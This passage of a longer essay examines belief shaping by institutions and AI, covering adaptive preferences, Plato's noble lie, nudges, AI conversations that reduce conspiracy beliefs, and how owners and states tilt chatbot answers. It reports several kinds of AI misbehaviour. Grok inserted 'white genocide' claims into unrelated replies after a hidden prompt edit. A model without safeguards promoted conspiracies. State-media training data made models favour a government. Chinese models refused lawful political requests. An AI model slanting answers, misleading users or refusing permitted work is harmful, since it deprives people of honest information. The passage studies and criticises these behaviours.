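| Test | Civic education | Honest company briefing | One-sided assistant |
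|---|---|---|---|
| Would the belief survive full knowledge of how it formed? | Probably, if lessons were frank about the country's faults | Yes, if the accounts support it | Often not |
| Would the belief have formed without the power? | Often not | Probably not, because only the company had the figures | Often not |
| Could the person have met and weighed the alternatives? | Yes, if pupils can hear the constitution's critics | Yes, if the union can question the figures | Only if staff can get the missing facts elsewhere |

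The full-knowledge test is Williams's own. It allows for compulsory schooling, because most adults who learn exactly how they were taught arithmetic will go on believing it. The company could apply the test by showing staff the chatbot's instructions and the missing profit figures, then asking again whether the pay freeze is fair.

The test's weakness is that people have to judge the new information by the beliefs they already hold. Williams saw that almost any belief would pass if people relied only on their current outlook, while judging beliefs by a completely external standard would make the test pointless. He therefore imagined people questioning their beliefs step by step. But the tutor in the factory town may have left the workers with no interest in doing so. If someone showed them its instructions, they might be grateful that the company had taken such trouble over them. Huxley's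 lower castes might not understand what they were being asked to judge.

We can't distinguish the honest briefing from the one-sided assistant by asking whether the belief would have formed without the power, because the answer is the same in all three cases. That test would also reject a person's belief in Boyle's Law if they would never have learned it outside a compulsory lesson. Newey adds that the question often has no definite answer. Without the indoctrination, a citizen might have rejected the regime in some circumstances and accepted it in others, and people tend to choose between these imagined pasts according to their politics. He presents this as an objection to Williams, but it doesn't affect the full-knowledge test, which depends on what people would think now and involves no imagined past.

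Newey's problem is less serious for a single AI system, because a randomised experiment can show how many more employees think the pay freeze is fair when they have the assistant. But the experiment can't identify which employees would have thought otherwise without it. And no experiment can show what the factory workers would have wanted after a different childhood, because there are too many possible childhoods.

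The alternatives test concerns the conditions in which people form their beliefs. An inspector can check whether a school library holds books by the government's critics, or whether employees can talk to a union without the company knowing. The test explains the unease about the factory town, where the tutor avoided the subject of other places, and what is wrong with Skinner's rule against arguing with other members.

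Access to information isn't enough to pass this test. The factory workers might all own phones and never think of looking up wages in the next town, because the tutor taught them not to be curious. So "could have weighed" must include having the skill and some inclination to compare. There's no exact threshold for either, but schools and employers can improve both by letting critics speak, publishing the figures and leaving people time to discuss them.

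None of the tests works well alone. An employer might use the alternatives test to design its communications and the full-knowledge test to check the result. A belief that fails both tests is poor evidence that an arrangement is fair, no matter how many people hold it.

### The fox and the grapes

Power can change what people want without teaching them anything. In *Sour grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to the options left to them. Elster argues that the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he expects to go without, so it is hard to justify keeping them from him on the grounds that he doesn't want them. He is responding to utilitarians, who judge arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants and might therefore say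 that the fox loses nothing.

The fox's wants change without anyone having to persuade it, unlike those of the workers in the factory town, where the company set out to shape them. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, the change is an unconscious response to the pain of wanting something out of reach. A company that never promotes warehouse workers might find in a staff survey that few of them say they want promotion. If it then cites the survey as its reason for not promoting them, it is using the result of its policy to defend the policy.

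Williams criticised a similar old argument, which held that the working classes had fewer good things but would not have appreciated finer ones, so everyone was equally satisfied. He pointed out that one can ask whether the same inequality produced this lack of appreciation.

Adapting isn't always bad for people. Kay, Jiminez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes Sweet Lemons*, note that political stability depends on the losers of an election accepting the result, and that businesses also benefit from people's ability to adapt to outcomes they did not want. A middle-aged dancer who comes to love teaching has adapted, and it would be strange to tell her that her new ambition isn't hers. Restoring people's options is one way to test whether a preference depends on the lack of them. If the company starts promoting warehouse workers and applications rise, the earlier survey did not reliably show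 what they wanted. If applications stay low, the workers may prefer their present jobs, or they may not yet believe the offer.

### When outsiders may discount what people say they want

In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Over the centuries, many people have preferred not to grant women some of the things she considers central to a good human life, or not to grant them equally. A policy that followed existing preferences would preserve this inequality.

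Serene Khader agrees that some preferences call for scrutiny but objects to treating the people who hold them as unable to think for themselves. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* describes oppressed people as making reasonable choices among the few options they have. She presents this as an alternative to views like Nussbaum's, which she thinks portray women as mere victims of their cultures. Khader thinks an adaptive preference is a problem because it doesn't lead to a flourishing life. She therefore concludes in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy* (2009) that identifying such preferences requires a theory of what is good for people.

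The disagreement makes a practical difference. Suppose a courier says she doesn't want an employment contract, because fixed hours would stop her looking after her mother. On Nussbaum's approach, a legislator could decide that couriers should have sick pay even if many of them say they don't want it. On Khader's approach, the legislator would start by assuming that the courier has thought sensibly about bad options, and would ask what she'd choose if she had help with her mother.

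Both approaches can justify giving the courier more options, but taking away the one she chose requires a much stronger argument. If she still turns down an employment contract after getting sick pay and help with her mother, outsiders have little reason left to doubt that she means it. This distinction also limits a danger in both theories, that the outsiders may have interests of their own. A company could commission a report saying that its workers didn't really want a union and that their wish for one was only an adaptation to years of bad management. Rossi's warning about judges in their own case would apply to whoever wrote it.

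### Thanks afterwards

The factory's managers might say that the workers' gratitude proves the tutor was good for them. This argument is appealing because people often judge their upbringing the same way. A woman who hated practising the piano at eight may be glad at thirty that her parents insisted.

As a general justification, however, the reasoning is circular. It uses the workers' approval to justify the tutor, but that approval deserves weight only if the tutor influenced them acceptably, which is the point in dispute. The same reasoning would also justify opposite results. Suppose a rival company raised children to despise settled work and move every year, and those children were just as grateful. Each group would pity the other, and we couldn't use their gratitude to decide which upbringing was better.

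Gratitude is evidence of a good upbringing only if people are more likely to express it after a good upbringing than after a bad one. Suppose we think an upbringing is equally likely to have been good or bad. If 90 per cent of people thank their parents after a good upbringing and 30 per cent do so after a bad one, one person's thanks should raise our estimate of the chance that her upbringing was good from 50 to 75 per cent. But if the upbringing also trains people to be grateful, so that 95 per cent thank their parents whether it was good or bad, the estimate stays at 50 per cent.

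The pianist's thanks are some evidence because she could easily have come to resent the lessons, as many people do. She has also met people who never learned an instrument, and she can give reasons for her gratitude that she did not get from her parents. The factory workers' thanks would be better evidence if some of them had spent a few years in another town, without the tutor, and still said they were glad to have had it. That would be a fair comparison, and the managers would have to accept the result if the workers came back angry.

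## The case for shaping beliefs for people's own good

The tutor in the factory town served the company that owned it. Belief shaping is easier to defend when the belief helps the people who hold it. Suppose a hospital wants its nurses to believe that it is safe and worthwhile to report their own mistakes. If they believe this, the hospital hears about faulty procedures early, which helps patients and also the next nurse who would have made the same mistake. The hospital could instead fine nurses who hide errors, or have supervisors watch them, but most nurses would like that less. The general argument for the hospital's approach is:

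1. People who live or work together need some shared beliefs and motives, because nobody can pay for or enforce everything they need from one another.
2. Institutions influence those beliefs and motives whether they mean to or not.
3. Shaping them on purpose is often gentler than cutting pay, making threats or using force.
4. The beliefs in question benefit the people who hold them.
5. Therefore, institutions may shape them on purpose.

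Someone could accept all four premises and still object to particular methods. The hospital might publish figures on what happened to nurses who reported mistakes, or it might invent a nurse who reported one and won a promotion. The argument justifies inventing the nurse only if benefiting people is enough to justify deceiving them, and that isn't one of the premises. The argument also leaves out the option of making the belief true, which the hospital could do by no longer punishing nurses who report mistakes.

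### Plato's myth of the metals

The best-known proposal to deceive people for the good of their community is in Plato's *Republic*. Socrates and his companions are designing an ideal city with three classes: rulers, soldiers who assist them, and farmers and craftsmen. Socrates suggests that the founders tell everyone what is usually called the noble lie ("just one royal lie" in Benjamin Jowett's translation).

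According to the story, the citizens only dreamed their childhood and education. They were really growing inside the earth, which also made their weapons and tools and then sent the citizens up to the surface. They should therefore defend the land as their mother and treat one another as family. But the god who formed them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron or bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Children usually have the same metal as their parents. If a ruler's child has iron or bronze in it, the rulers must send it without pity to live among the farmers and craftsmen, and a craftsman's child with gold or silver must move up. An oracle has foretold that the city will fall if someone of iron or bronze ever guards it.

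Socrates is embarrassed by the story and hesitates before telling it. When he asks whether the citizens could ever believe it, his companion Glaucon says the first generation won't but their descendants might. Socrates hopes that believing it would make people care more for the city and each other.

Plato's lie is less self-serving than most official myths. Socrates wants the rulers to believe it too, if possible, and they give up the most. They may not own land or even touch gold and silver, because they supposedly have divine gold and silver in their souls and don't need the human kind. Akerlof and Kranton describe a milder version of the same idea, in which army officers accept modest pay because of how they see themselves.

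The city may well need loyalty and a division of labour, but that doesn't mean it needs a false belief. The founders could tell a farmer truthfully that the city depends on her crops. They also plan to test future rulers for years before giving them power, and they could show her the results. The myth helps them only when such evidence doesn't settle the matter, for example when the farmer thinks the rulers misjudged her son. Because nobody can see the metal in the myth, she can't dispute their judgement as she could dispute a test result.

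### Secret morality and publicity

A noble lie stops working once people find out about it. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick explained in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) why a utilitarian, who judges actions by how much happiness they produce, might sometimes have to keep a sound moral view secret. Rules such as "don't lie" do good because people rely on them. Breaking a rule sometimes does more good than keeping it, but if everyone knew about the exception, many people would misuse it and the rule would lose its value.

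A senior nurse might tell a frightened colleague that her mistake was trivial, when it wasn't, so that she can finish her shift safely. If all the nurses knew their seniors did this, such words would reassure nobody. On Sidgwick's reasoning, the lie could be right if it stayed secret and wrong if the hospital made it a policy. He concluded that it may be right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. He published the view that morality may need secrets, but thought it best to keep quiet about it. He recognised the paradox and expected it to disappear in a community made up only of enlightened utilitarians.

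Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it lets a small elite manage a population that doesn't share its principles. Secrecy is also a practical problem because it keeps the people most likely to notice the elite's miscalculations from checking its reasoning. The senior nurse may be wrong that the truth would have made her colleague dangerous, but the colleague can't correct her without knowing that the truth was withheld.

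The American philosopher John Rawls ruled out secret principles in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would have in it. His publicity condition requires them to choose on the understanding that everyone will know the principles. Rawls noted that this excludes Plato's noble lie. In later work he extended the condition to the reasons behind the principles, and argued that a just society should not need false beliefs to remain stable.

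A follower of Sidgwick could say that this assumes what is in dispute. If secrecy would make everyone happier, people choosing principles might want to allow it. But Rawls's choosers must keep the agreement they make, and they can't judge whether they could live with terms that others will hide from them. They would also have to consider that they might be among the deceived.

An institution can meet the publicity condition by disclosing its policy, without announcing each act of influence. A hospital can tell staff that it sends fake phishing emails to see who clicks on them, without saying when the next one will come. Staff then know the policy and can argue against it. The senior nurse's reassuring lie would fail this condition, because it works only if her colleague doesn't know that senior nurses tell such lies.

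### Influence that nobody can avoid

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the term "nudge", rely heavily on the premise that influence is unavoidable. In *Nudge* (2008), they imagine Carolyn, who runs school cafeterias and learns that children eat more of whatever she puts in the most convenient place. She could arrange the food to make the children healthier, to maximise profits, or at random. She can't give them what they would choose without her influence, because what they choose depends on the arrangement. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should choose the healthy arrangement, since the children remain free to take something else.

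Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi applied similar thinking to employees who saved too little for retirement. Under their plan, Save More Tomorrow, employees agreed in advance to save part of each future pay rise and could leave at any time. At the first company to use it, 78 per cent of those offered the plan joined. Over 40 months, participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of pay. The plan took advantage of people's tendency to stick with an existing arrangement, but it did so openly and helped them do something many already wanted to do.

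The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to the general argument that influencing people on purpose is permissible because they are always subject to some accidental influence. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he will inevitably bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for his interview. The fact that some bumping was unavoidable doesn't excuse this bump.

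A defender of nudges can point out that Jones harms his rival, while Carolyn helps the children. That difference is real, but the defence then rests on the benefit to the children rather than on the influence being unavoidable. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) adds that a nudge that benefits people may still be undesirable on balance if it is manipulative and undermines their autonomy.

Much influence is also avoidable. Carolyn has to put some food at eye level, and an AI assistant that explains a pension has to mention one fact before another. But the assistant doesn't have to raise the subject when an employee is tired, or keep a record of which worries make her easier to persuade. The premise that influence is unavoidable doesn't cover these choices.

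Thaler and Sunstein adopt a version of Rawls's publicity condition, under which a government should not use a nudge that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. They recommend the same standard to companies. This is less demanding than requiring disclosure, because a company that sincerely believes it could defend its methods to its staff may never have to do so.

### Equal pay and a sense of duty

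A firm can shape a worker's beliefs and cut her pay at the same time. In the example based on Akerlof and Kranton's model, the worker's new pride let the firm pay her less for the same effort. Threats can also be easier to resist than a new belief, because a worker who feels threatened usually knows she has something to complain about. Persuasion is clearly gentler when the alternative is force and the worker can examine the reasons, as when a hospital explains a vaccine instead of making it compulsory.

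The political theorist Joseph Carens proposed a way to use moral motives without letting employers keep the savings. In *Equality, Moral Incentives, and the Market* (1981), he describes an economy that keeps firms, markets and unequal wages, but whose tax system leaves everyone with the same income after tax. People work hard because they were brought up to take satisfaction in fulfilling a social duty to earn as much as they can before tax. High wages still show where work is most valuable, and people still choose their own jobs, unlike the citizens in Plato's city.

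Suppose that in a country of a million workers, a surgeon who earns $200,000 before tax would rather be a gardener, a job that pays $40,000. If she changes jobs, total earnings fall by $160,000, which costs each worker, including her, 16 cents when spread over all of them. She has almost no financial reason to remain a surgeon, so she will stay only if her sense of duty outweighs her preference for gardening.

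Carens answers the objection that this asks too much of human nature by arguing that people also learn to want high incomes. Beyond basic needs, much of the satisfaction that money brings depends on what a society teaches people to admire, so his scheme would replace one learned motive with another. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the desire for a large salary is natural and the desire to contribute is indoctrination, but it doesn't show that the new motive would be strong enough. The Dutch and German respondents in the study by De Schouwer and colleagues would, on average, give up only a small part of their pay for a job that did more good. But they grew up with unequal pay, so their answers are weak evidence about people raised as Carens describes.

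Carens's scheme can meet the publicity condition, because a government could tell citizens exactly what it teaches children about work and why, and many might still approve. Adults could vote to change the lessons, although children can't refuse them. If the same government taught people both the duty and the reasons to accept its taxes, Williams's critical theory principle would still count against using their acceptance to justify its power.

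Carens wrote long before chatbots, so any conclusion about what AI would change is an inference. AI might help most without shaping beliefs, by advising the surgeon on where her skills would do the most good, including in jobs whose wages understate their value. That would correct a weakness in Carens's scheme, which uses market pay to measure what people contribute.

An AI tutor could also teach every child the sense of duty, but no experiment suggests that this would produce a motive strong enough to last through a working life. The chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were good at getting people to sign petitions but had little effect on how much they donated. Carens's proposal would require people to spend decades giving up most of the financial reward for their effort.

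If a tutor did succeed, it would make people easier to exploit. Workers who care about money work less when their pay falls, which gives rulers and employers a reason not to take too much. People who work mainly from duty might keep working while officials quietly took a larger share for themselves. The duty could also make people unhappy if AI systems took over much of the paid work, because someone who had learned to measure her worth by her pre-tax earnings might be unable to earn much, however hard she tried.

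### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

AI systems have already reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, a purpose that many people would endorse. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in a sentence, and each person rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assigned people to discuss with the AI either the theory or an unrelated subject, such as whether cats are better than dogs. For the first group, they gave the AI each person's reasons and told it to persuade that person that the theory was wrong. The conversations had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes on average.

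Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent, and the reduction was still there two months later. In the *Levers* study, by contrast, more than half of the shift in political opinions had disappeared after a month. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

In June 2026, the journal *Science* issued a warning about the study. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September, which include 2,044 believers with complete ratings and still show a fall in belief of about 20 per cent that lasts two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*,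 the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

The original participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers had described it as neutral. To test whether the effect depended on this or on some other feature of the conversation, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Just the Facts*, 2026) changed one feature at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers.

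| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly weaker. In that version, the AI said it disagreed, told stories and appealed to people's feelings, for example by asking them to think about the victims of the 11 September attacks. It made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. In the standard version and three others, people's beliefs also weakened more when the AI used more evidence and cited more sources, but not when it was friendlier or told more stories. In a second experiment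 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, one written message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation.

The version without evidence also lacked sources and precision, so the experiment doesn't show which of the three mattered most. But it does show that the method works mainly by giving people reasons they can examine. This makes it rational persuasion, which needs much less moral defence than a noble lie.

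### Open, true and free to refuse

Telling people about the AI's aim had no detectable effect on how well the conversations worked, but the true effect could have been anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 2.5. Orchinik and Rand, however, found that a warning roughly halved AI's influence on political opinions. The results may differ because they told people that an AI might manipulate them or present one side, not just that it would try to persuade them. Another possible reason is that most political questions, unlike most conspiracy theories, have good arguments on both sides, so a person who expects a one-sided case is right to discount it.

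Truth matters because the same method can spread false beliefs, as Costello and colleagues found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Among people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. People also thought the AI that promoted the theory made stronger arguments and gave them more new information, so trusting whichever AI seemed more informative would not have protected them.

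Telling the AI to use only accurate information cut the increase to 4.6 points, and the AI still debunked about as well as before. The remaining increase came partly from true statements that the AI selected or combined in misleading ways, like the company chatbot that mentioned falling orders but not rising profits. A rule requiring an AI to be truthful therefore has to cover the overall impression it gives as well as each sentence.

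A chatbot can correct fewer false beliefs if people are free to refuse to talk to it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello and colleagues thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to one. They suggested studying ways to encourage people to take part, including rewards and school lessons, but pupils usually can't refuse a lesson. People may also keep depending on whoever runs the chatbot to correct their beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that such conversations corrected particular beliefs but didn't make people better at judging new claims themselves.

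To meet all three conditions, the hospital would publish its full record on mistakes, say that it wants more nurses to report them, and let anyone ignore the assistant that answers questions about the record. Few people would object to this, but most would see it as no more than honest management. Using AI makes it easier to answer each nurse's particular doubts, but it doesn't entitle the hospital to do anything that would be wrong for a good manager with enough time. Plato's myth could not meet these conditions, because anyone who learned that it was false would no longer have a reason to believe it.

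The conditions apply less well to motives than to beliefs. Pride in one's work isn't true or false, so a fact-checker can't decide whether a hospital encourages too much of it. The hospital can still be honest about the facts the pride depends on, such as whether the nurses' extra hours help patients or merely make up for unfilled jobs. Children are a harder case, because adults have to teach them some motives before they are old enough to consent.

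Even if an assistant answers every question truthfully and nurses can switch it off, someone still has to choose which subjects it raises. It could often bring up reporting mistakes and never mention understaffing. Over time, nurses might come to see errors as theirs to correct rather than the hospital's to prevent by hiring more people.

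## Concentrated control over what the public believes

If a hospital's AI assistant never mentions understaffing, the omission affects a few thousand nurses, who can see for themselves how many people are on the ward. The owner of a popular chatbot decides what it will discuss with millions of people, often on subjects they can't check. Where a government can give that owner orders, one office can decide this for a whole country. How much this matters depends on what the owner gains by slanting the answers, and on whether users would notice and could go elsewhere.

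### Grok and South Africa

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies to unrelated questions on Musk's social network X. Newsday (2025) reported that it did this when users asked about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa.

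xAI said that an employee had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, at 3:15 in the morning, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Even if no one senior wanted the change, one person was able to alter what Grok told everybody. Golbeck thought that someone had written the answer into Grok's instructions and, by mistake, made it come up far too often. If she was right, the public found out only because of the mistake. A version that slanted nothing except answers about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

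xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop staff from changing them without review. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it also promised a team to watch for problems around the clock.

### Ways to tilt an answer

Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to change a chatbot's answers. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes a user who asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, a concern he often raises.

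The effects of a general instruction are harder to control. Fortune (2025) reported in July that new instructions told Grok to assume that some information in the media was biased. To measure the effect of such changes, The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

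Post-training can bias a model without leaving any instruction for outsiders to read, so few political cases are documented. Outsiders can compare successive releases, as *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) did with questions about abortion. In February 2026, Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 per cent of its answers to the first question and the first message pressing it for a view. In July, Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives, and the content of its answers had changed significantly. Such a comparison can show that a model's behaviour changed, but it can't establish whether xAI changed the training or the instructions, or what the company intended.

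A government may be able to influence a model through its training data without controlling the developer. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would still collect most of the material.

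To test the effect of such text, Waight and colleagues gave a small open model, Llama 2, extra training on it. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The original model's answers described China as an autocracy, and the retrained model's answers disputed this. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken largely within their borders, models portrayed the government more favourably in that language where the state had more control of the media. This last result is only a correlation, and the researchers think the influence has so far been mostly unintentional. Their first tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, who worked on the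 study, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates, though memorising a phrase doesn't mean a model will express the same view in its answers.

Independent publishers may be increasing governments' influence over AI answers by keeping their own work out of training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) examined pages from state-owned or state-funded media in a large collection of English web text. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39 per cent of these pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. The recent jump came mainly from editorially independent broadcasters blocking the programs that collect text for AI training. State media of all kinds still made up only 0.19 per cent of the English pages in 2025, so the effect on English answers may be small, but they made up 17.8 per cent of all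 pages in Uyghur.

Developers can also filter this material out. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports removing some Russian-language text because Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's. That seems a reasonable correction, but a company that wanted to please a government could use the same technique to remove criticism of that government.

A chatbot that searches the web depends on its sources as well as its training. In February 2025, Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump, and xAI blamed an employee for that too. Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media before asking them about territorial disputes, and the answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language articles, which governments write for foreigners, had the strongest effect.

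The owner of an AI system can even write the sources that such systems cite. xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by its own model, in October 2025, and AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by the following March. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's, using software that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. The software rated nine in ten of Grokipedia's Republican biographies as more conservative than Wikipedia's, but only about half of its Democratic ones. On both sites, the estimated slant was more conservative for politicians with more conservative voting records, but it rose about twice as steeply on Grokipedia.

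This looks more like a model describing each politician as their supporters would than like favouritism. Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000 got no detectable extra help. The software also can't fully separate taking a side from describing one. Even so, the case is a reason not to assume that every tilt in an owner's product serves the owner's plans.

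### Refusing to answer on a government's orders

China is the clearest case of a state commanding the companies that own AI systems. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before releasing them and must prevent illegal content by screening and retraining their models.

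Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the questions, while none of the American models refused more than 3 per cent. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

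Learning from censored text, without any order from the state, probably doesn't fully explain why Chinese models refuse more. The effect of that text should be strongest when people ask in Chinese, but the gap between Chinese and English questions was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models also refused far less on topics that the government lets people discuss. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, dates from before the 2023 rules. Pan and Xu acknowledge that none of this proves the rules caused the refusals, and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate.

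*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a better comparison, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Every request concerned lawful, nonviolent political activity.

| Share of English requests refused | About China | About a foreign democracy | About a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-developed models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| US-developed models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

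For example, the Chinese model Kimi produced a detailed plan when a user wanted help with a lawful petition in Canada, but it declined to help with the same petition in China and pointed the user to official channels. American models were also more cautious about China, so this kind of bias can arise without an order from Beijing, but the difference was much larger in the Chinese models.

The Chinese models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government. They refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise supporters and 24 per cent of requests to express support. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that could lead people to act together. The models distinguish less sharply between criticism and organising than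 those censors did, since they also refused 42 per cent of requests only to criticise the government.

A refusal to help organise a petition can stop people from finding out how many others share their opinion of the government, even though it doesn't change that opinion. The message-blocking chat app that Amazon considered for its staff could similarly stop workers from finding out how many colleagues share their views.

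### Why an elite might want a divided public

These cases show that owners and states can slant AI answers, but they don't show what owners and states would want the public to believe if persuasion became cheap and reliable. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) uses a mathematical model to argue that a ruling elite may do better with an evenly divided public than with one that agrees with it.

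In each period of the model, the elite chooses between two policies, such as higher or lower military spending. Circumstances determine which one it prefers, and it can enact that policy only if at least half the public supports it. Enacting its preferred policy is worth 1 to the elite. Shifting support by a share x of the public costs k times x squared, so doubling the shift quadruples the cost.

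In the final period, the elite has no future to think about. If k is 25 and 40 per cent of people support its policy, the elite has to move 10 per cent of the public to reach a majority, which costs 25 × 0.1² = 0.25, well below the benefit of 1. From 30 per cent, which is 20 percentage points short of a majority, the cost is exactly 1, and from any lower starting point the elite does better to give up. If better technology cuts k to 4, moving half the public costs 4 × 0.5² = 1, so the cost doesn't exceed the benefit from any starting point.

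In a version with k = 25 again and an earlier period added, 65 per cent of people support higher spending. The elite also wants higher spending today, but there is an even chance that it will want lower spending tomorrow. If it does nothing today, it has a one-in-two chance of having to move opinion by 15 points later at a cost of 0.56, so its expected cost is 0.28. If it pushes support down to 60 per cent today, it pays 0.06 now and expects to pay 0.125 later, or about 0.19 in total. The elite therefore expects to spend less if it weakens support for a policy it currently wants.

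Over many periods, the same reasoning leads a lone elite to push public opinion towards an even split and never away from one. A divided public is useful because the elite can get a majority for either policy by persuading very few people. Cheaper persuasion makes it worthwhile to push opinion towards an even split from more initial levels of support. At 75 per cent support in the two-period example, the elite would leave opinion alone if the cost parameter k were 25, but would push support down to about 67 per cent if k were 4.

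An elite that expects to lose power to a rival can prefer a more united public. Suppose the rival will be in power tomorrow and will always want the opposite of what the first elite wants. If 60 per cent support today's policy and k is 25, the rival can reverse the majority at a cost of 0.25. If the first elite raises support to 70 per cent, reversing the majority would cost the rival 1, as much as it could gain. The first elite has an even chance of still wanting the policy tomorrow, so its expected gain from this protection is 0.5, which exceeds the 0.25 cost of raising support.

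That protection disappears when persuasion is cheap. At k = 4, the first elite would have to raise support to 100 per cent to deter its rival. This would cost 0.64 for an expected gain of 0.5, so the elite leaves support at 60 per cent, where the rival can easily reverse it. Kunievsky solved longer contests by computer and found the same pattern. When rivals compete, expensive persuasion can favour cohesion, while very cheap persuasion pulls the public back towards an even split.

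The model explains an incentive, but its assumptions favor the persuader. In the model, opinion moves by exactly the amount the elite pays for and stays there until someone pays to move it again. Real opinions may drift back, as they did in the *Levers* study, in which case a 20-point lead would not protect anyone for long. An elite that aims to persuade exactly half the public also loses its policy if it falls even slightly short.

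In the model, only the group in power can persuade people, so newspapers, unions and the opposition have no influence. Nobody has measured k for a real government, and it probably differs between a new issue and one that people have argued about for decades. "Polarisation" in the model means an even split, which can exist without hostility between the two halves.

A more serious omission from the model is loyalty. An elite could teach people to support whatever it decides. This would suit the elite better than a divided public, because it would never have to change anyone's mind about military spending again. Where that is possible, the model's argument for division fails. By Williams's critical theory principle, neither kind of majority would help to justify the policy, because the elite produced that majority.

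### Labour as a limit on rulers

A ruler who ignored public opinion altogether would still need people to work. This is the basis of an old argument about what keeps governments in check:

1. Rulers depend on ordinary people to produce goods, pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army.
2. People can refuse to do these things, or do them badly.
3. To get their cooperation, rulers have to offer something in return, such as wages, public services or a vote.
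4. If machines do the work, a refusal costs the ruler little.
5. Therefore, automation weakens people's ability to limit their rulers.

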